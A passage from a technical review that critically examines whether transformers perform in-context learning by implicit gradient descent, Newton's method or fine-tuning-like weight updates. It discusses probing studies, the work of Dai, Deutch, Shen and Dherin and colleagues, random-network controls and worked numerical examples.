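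The width of trained transformers is evidence against the Sherman–Morrison construction. Transformers with hidden sizes of 16 and 32 came close to ridge regression in 8 and 16 dimensions. An 8-by-8 inverse matrix has 64 entries, or 36 using its symmetry, which is too many for a token with 16 slots, but a weight vector or a transformed query would fit.

### What probes can recover

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes to recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ (7 in the running example) and the least-squares weight vector (1.4 in the running example) from the network's activations in four-dimensional problems. The sum became recoverable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12.

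The probes found both mainly at the label token of the most recent example, which is the earliest position where a decoder has the whole pair. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another network on prompts that all had the same $w$, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes on that network recovered $\sum_i y_i x_i$ much less accurately.

A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the network doesn't store these quantities as plainly as the constructions do. The order in which they appear also fits several algorithms. Gradient descent from zero computes $\sum_i y_i x_i$ in its first step, and the closed-form least-squares solution and Newton's iteration use the same sum. To find out whether later layers use a quantity that a probe recovers, one would have to change that quantity and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

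### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

How fast a network's predictions improve from layer to layer can distinguish methods that end at the same solution. As in the running example, $k$ Newton iterations from a multiple of the identity matrix match $2^k$ gradient steps. Each layer should therefore add a fixed number of gradient steps if the network runs gradient descent, but double the equivalent total if it runs Newton's method.

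Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, find that convergence in trained transformers is closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. This agrees with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that deeper linear networks outperform plain gradient descent. But this similarity doesn't show which circuit a decoder uses. The Newton construction by Giannou and colleagues needs full attention, and storing its matrix in a single token takes order $d^2$ slots, more than the narrow decoders above had.

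### Is in-context learning a kind of fine-tuning?

In the constructions, a transformer uses gradient descent to fit a small model, such as $w \cdot x$, in its activations. Work on language models often uses the term differently. For example, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that the examples in the prompt act like a gradient update to the transformer's own weights, as if someone had fine-tuned it on them.

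Their argument starts from the identity that linear attention adds a matrix of outer products to whatever the layer would compute without the examples. With the softmax removed, the output for a query vector $q$ is

$$\Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr) q ,$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the examples and $W_0$ contains the contribution of the other tokens. Since a gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, Dai and colleagues call the attention values "meta-gradients".

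This algebraic rewriting works for any attention weights, including random ones, and doesn't specify a loss that the update reduces. In the running example, where the keys are 1 and 2, the values 3 and 2 change the slope by 7 times the step size, which is a gradient step on the squared error. The values −3 and 0.5 change it by −2 times the step size, which has the same algebraic form but makes the fit worse. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needed particular weights to make the values equal the residuals, and Dai and colleagues don't show that pretraining produces anything similar.

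Their case for language models depends on experiments. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks, giving each model up to 32 examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. To make the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, for one pass, with the examples in the same order as in the prompt.

| Average over six tasks | 1.3B | 2.7B |
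| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrects | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Cosine between the prompt's change and a random change | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Similarity of attention scores to the original model | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Similarity of attention scores to the fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 |
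| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The 85.6% is weaker evidence than it appears, because any accurate method would score well on this measure. On the sentiment task SST2, for example, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly answers 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrects. The cosine of 0.186, an angle of about 79 degrees, is far from random in a space with so many dimensions, but two different algorithms that both improve the answers could be that similar.

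The procedures also differ in how much they improve accuracy. Averaged over the six tasks, putting the examples in the prompt raises the smaller model's accuracy by 20 points, while fine-tuning on them raises it by 9. Part of this gap may exist because Dai and colleagues chose the set of examples that worked best in the prompt.

"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" also tests whether momentum, which often improves gradient descent, improves attention. Adding a decaying average of past values to attention raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% in models with 350 million parameters. This is some evidence that attention works like gradient descent, but the added term also gives recent tokens extra weight, which may help for unrelated reasons.

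### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights can't learn in context, so it gives a baseline for these similarity scores. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, added this control, and corrected two of the measures.

Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting the original output. This creates similarity where there is none. Suppose that the original output is $z$ and that two procedures add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$ and perpendicular to it. Both sums have length $2\lVert z \rVert$, so the scaled changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. Their cosine is

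$$\frac{(r - z)\cdot(r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac14 ,$$

which is higher than the averages that Dai and colleagues report. The bias depends on the size of the change. Random vectors half as long as $z$ would give only about 0.05. On the real model, leaving out the scaling lowers the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other correction concerns attention scores. Dai and colleagues compared the scores themselves, which the original model largely determines. Deutch and colleagues compare the changes in the scores. Averaging their results over the five tasks that include the control gives:

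| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, with trained embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining either makes no difference to the similarity of the attention outputs or lowers it, which is strong evidence that the measure doesn't detect a learned algorithm. The result for attention scores is less clear-cut, because the pretrained model has the highest average similarity and a clear lead on three of the five tasks. The word "comparable" in the paper's abstract therefore fits the outputs better than the scores.

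### Layers that would need to see ahead

Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In ordinary fine-tuning, backpropagation starts from the loss at the end of the network, so the update to a lower layer depends on the layers above it, and a forward pass can't reproduce that update in the same layer.

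The constructions for regression avoid this problem because the small model they train is linear. Its gradient is a residual times an input, which a layer can compute directly. The problem arises only if the model being trained is the transformer itself.

A variant of gradient descent without the backward flow of information between layers tests whether the direction of that flow matters. It converts each layer's output into a next-token prediction and updates the layer using only the loss on that prediction. On average over six tasks, this change raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336, but both fell on the news-topic task AGNews.

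Even the higher scores are low. The modified method also makes much larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues say they can't rule out that this or another side effect explains the gain. Their results count against the claim that every layer mimics fine-tuning, but a looser correspondence, perhaps in only some layers, remains possible.

### Which procedures depend on the order of the examples?

Shen and colleagues tested the fine-tuning hypothesis by varying the order of examples. They gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned it on the same examples with full-batch gradient descent, SGD and Adam, a common variant of SGD with adaptive step sizes. The outputs varied considerably more with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning with any of the three methods. The ranking was the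 same for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

Full-batch descent ignores order, so the result rules it out as an exact account of these models. Deutch and colleagues reply that applying gradient descent to one example at a time removes the contradiction, and that Dai and colleagues had done exactly that. The running example shows how much the answer depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Slope if (1, 3) comes first | Slope if (2, 2) comes first |
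| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-batch descent, completed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One online pass, step size 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Many passes in a fixed order, step size 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.48 |
| Masked layers that store residuals, in the limit | 1 | 3 |

The comparison with SGD does address a procedure that depends on order. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes over the examples), measured the variation every 20, and report that it shrinks as training continues. But an online pass is a single epoch, and they don't report a measurement there. They also updated LLaMA's own weights, so we can learn little from the experiment about a small model held in the activations.

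Order sensitivity isn't evidence for online descent either, since position codes or the mask can cause it without any learning from the examples.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples

Shen and colleagues then compared the two ways of using examples on four classification tasks, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer, where they guessed a small internal model might be. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

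All versions of fine-tuning differed clearly from in-context learning. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave more similar outputs than a prompt and a fine-tuned model. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached only 0.42 accuracy on AGNews and 0.49 on SST-2. It needed 512 examples to reach 0.69 and 0.75, about what a few examples in the prompt achieve. The gap was about the same in smaller models, down to 1.5 billion parameters.

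This is good evidence against an equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against an internal learning algorithm, because Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible subsets of weights. The small model could also be outside the weights, as in the constructions above, where its parameters are in the activations. No fine-tuning of a value matrix would imitate that.

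They also object that von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is less convincing because the zeros depend on how the construction arranges data within the token vectors. If we rotate every token vector and adjust the matrices to match, the network computes the same thing with hardly any zeros. Their observation that GPT-J's weights keep changing late in pretraining while its in-context accuracy stays level is also less convincing, since many different weights can implement the same algorithm.

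### Learning a task or recognising it

Unlike a regression prompt, a translation prompt doesn't contain everything needed to compute the answer. No procedure can work out that "chien" means "dog" from the translations of "maison" and "chat" alone, so the model must have learned the word in pretraining. The examples mainly show it which task to perform. Shen and colleagues suggest this as a reason why a few examples in the prompt help more than fine-tuning on them.

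If the examples only identify the task, their labels should matter less than they do in regression. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for and against this. Min and colleagues found that random labels reduce accuracy only slightly. Wei and colleagues found that this depends on model size, and that larger models start to learn from switched labels. Least squares would follow the labels in either case. A language model may therefore combine recall with some learning from labels, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

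### A weight update for every prompt

Dherin and colleagues derive a new version of the weight-update idea. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they keep the softmax, and they put the update in the feed-forward network that follows the attention layer.

Let $a(x)$ be the attention output for a query token on its own, and $a(C, x)$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. The feed-forward network first multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$. We can remove the context and get the same result by adding to $W$ the matrix

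$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\bigl(a(C,x) - a(x)\bigr)\,a(x)^\top}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a(x)$ gives $W a(C,x)$, the same result as with the context. The update is a single outer product, so it has rank one, and it is the smallest matrix that works. With residual connections, a bias has to change too. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of layers and check it on a ten-layer regression transformer, where the two computations agree to about $10^{-6}$.

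Each query needs its own $\Delta W$, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. For example, if $W = (3, 1)$, $a(x) = (1, 0)$ and $a(C, x) = (1, 2)$, the context raises the result from 3 to 5. Adding $\Delta W = (2, 0)$ to $W$ gives the same result without the context, but this update has no effect on another query with $a(x') = (0, 1)$.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, which Dherin and colleagues compare to online gradient descent. The loss at each step is

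$$L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W),$$

where $\Delta_i$ measures how much the next token changes the attention output. This loss is linear in $W$, so its gradient is simply $\Delta_i$. One can write any sequence of matrices in this way, even a random one, and a linear loss generally has no minimum to approach. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the gradient form is a consequence of algebra. The general theorem holds for untrained networks and for prompts without any task, so it can't by itself show that a model learns one.

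The updates do correspond to a real task loss in one special case. With linear attention, a single linear layer in place of the feed-forward network, and suitable weights, they add up to one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Every update starts from the original weights, so this is a full-batch step and the order of the examples doesn't affect it. This is another proof of what a layer can represent, and it is close to von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

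For softmax attention, their evidence comes from a transformer pretrained for regression. They fine-tuned its feed-forward weights by SGD on the same examples and found that the loss fell in a similar way and the SGD and implicit updates pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implicit updates track the task, at least in a network trained for it. Repeating the comparison on an untrained network, the control that Deutch and colleagues used, would help show how much of the similarity comes from training.

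Another of their experiments replaces attention with a recurrent network. As the prompt grows, the implicit updates shrink towards zero with attention but stay unstable with the recurrent network. They see this as one reason attention is better at in-context learning. But softmax attention returns an average, and adding one item to an average over $n$ items usually changes it by only about $1/n$, so the updates could shrink whether or not the network learns anything.

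Dherin and colleagues also try to replace the many query-specific updates with a single one by fitting a matrix to the updates for up to 100 queries. In a one-layer regression model, the matrix works better on new queries as the number of fitted queries grows. Using a single update is closer to what fine-tuning does, but this update is only an approximation, and someone has to compute it outside the model.

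*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the derivation to additional token positions and transformer blocks. The update still has rank one. The paper leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.
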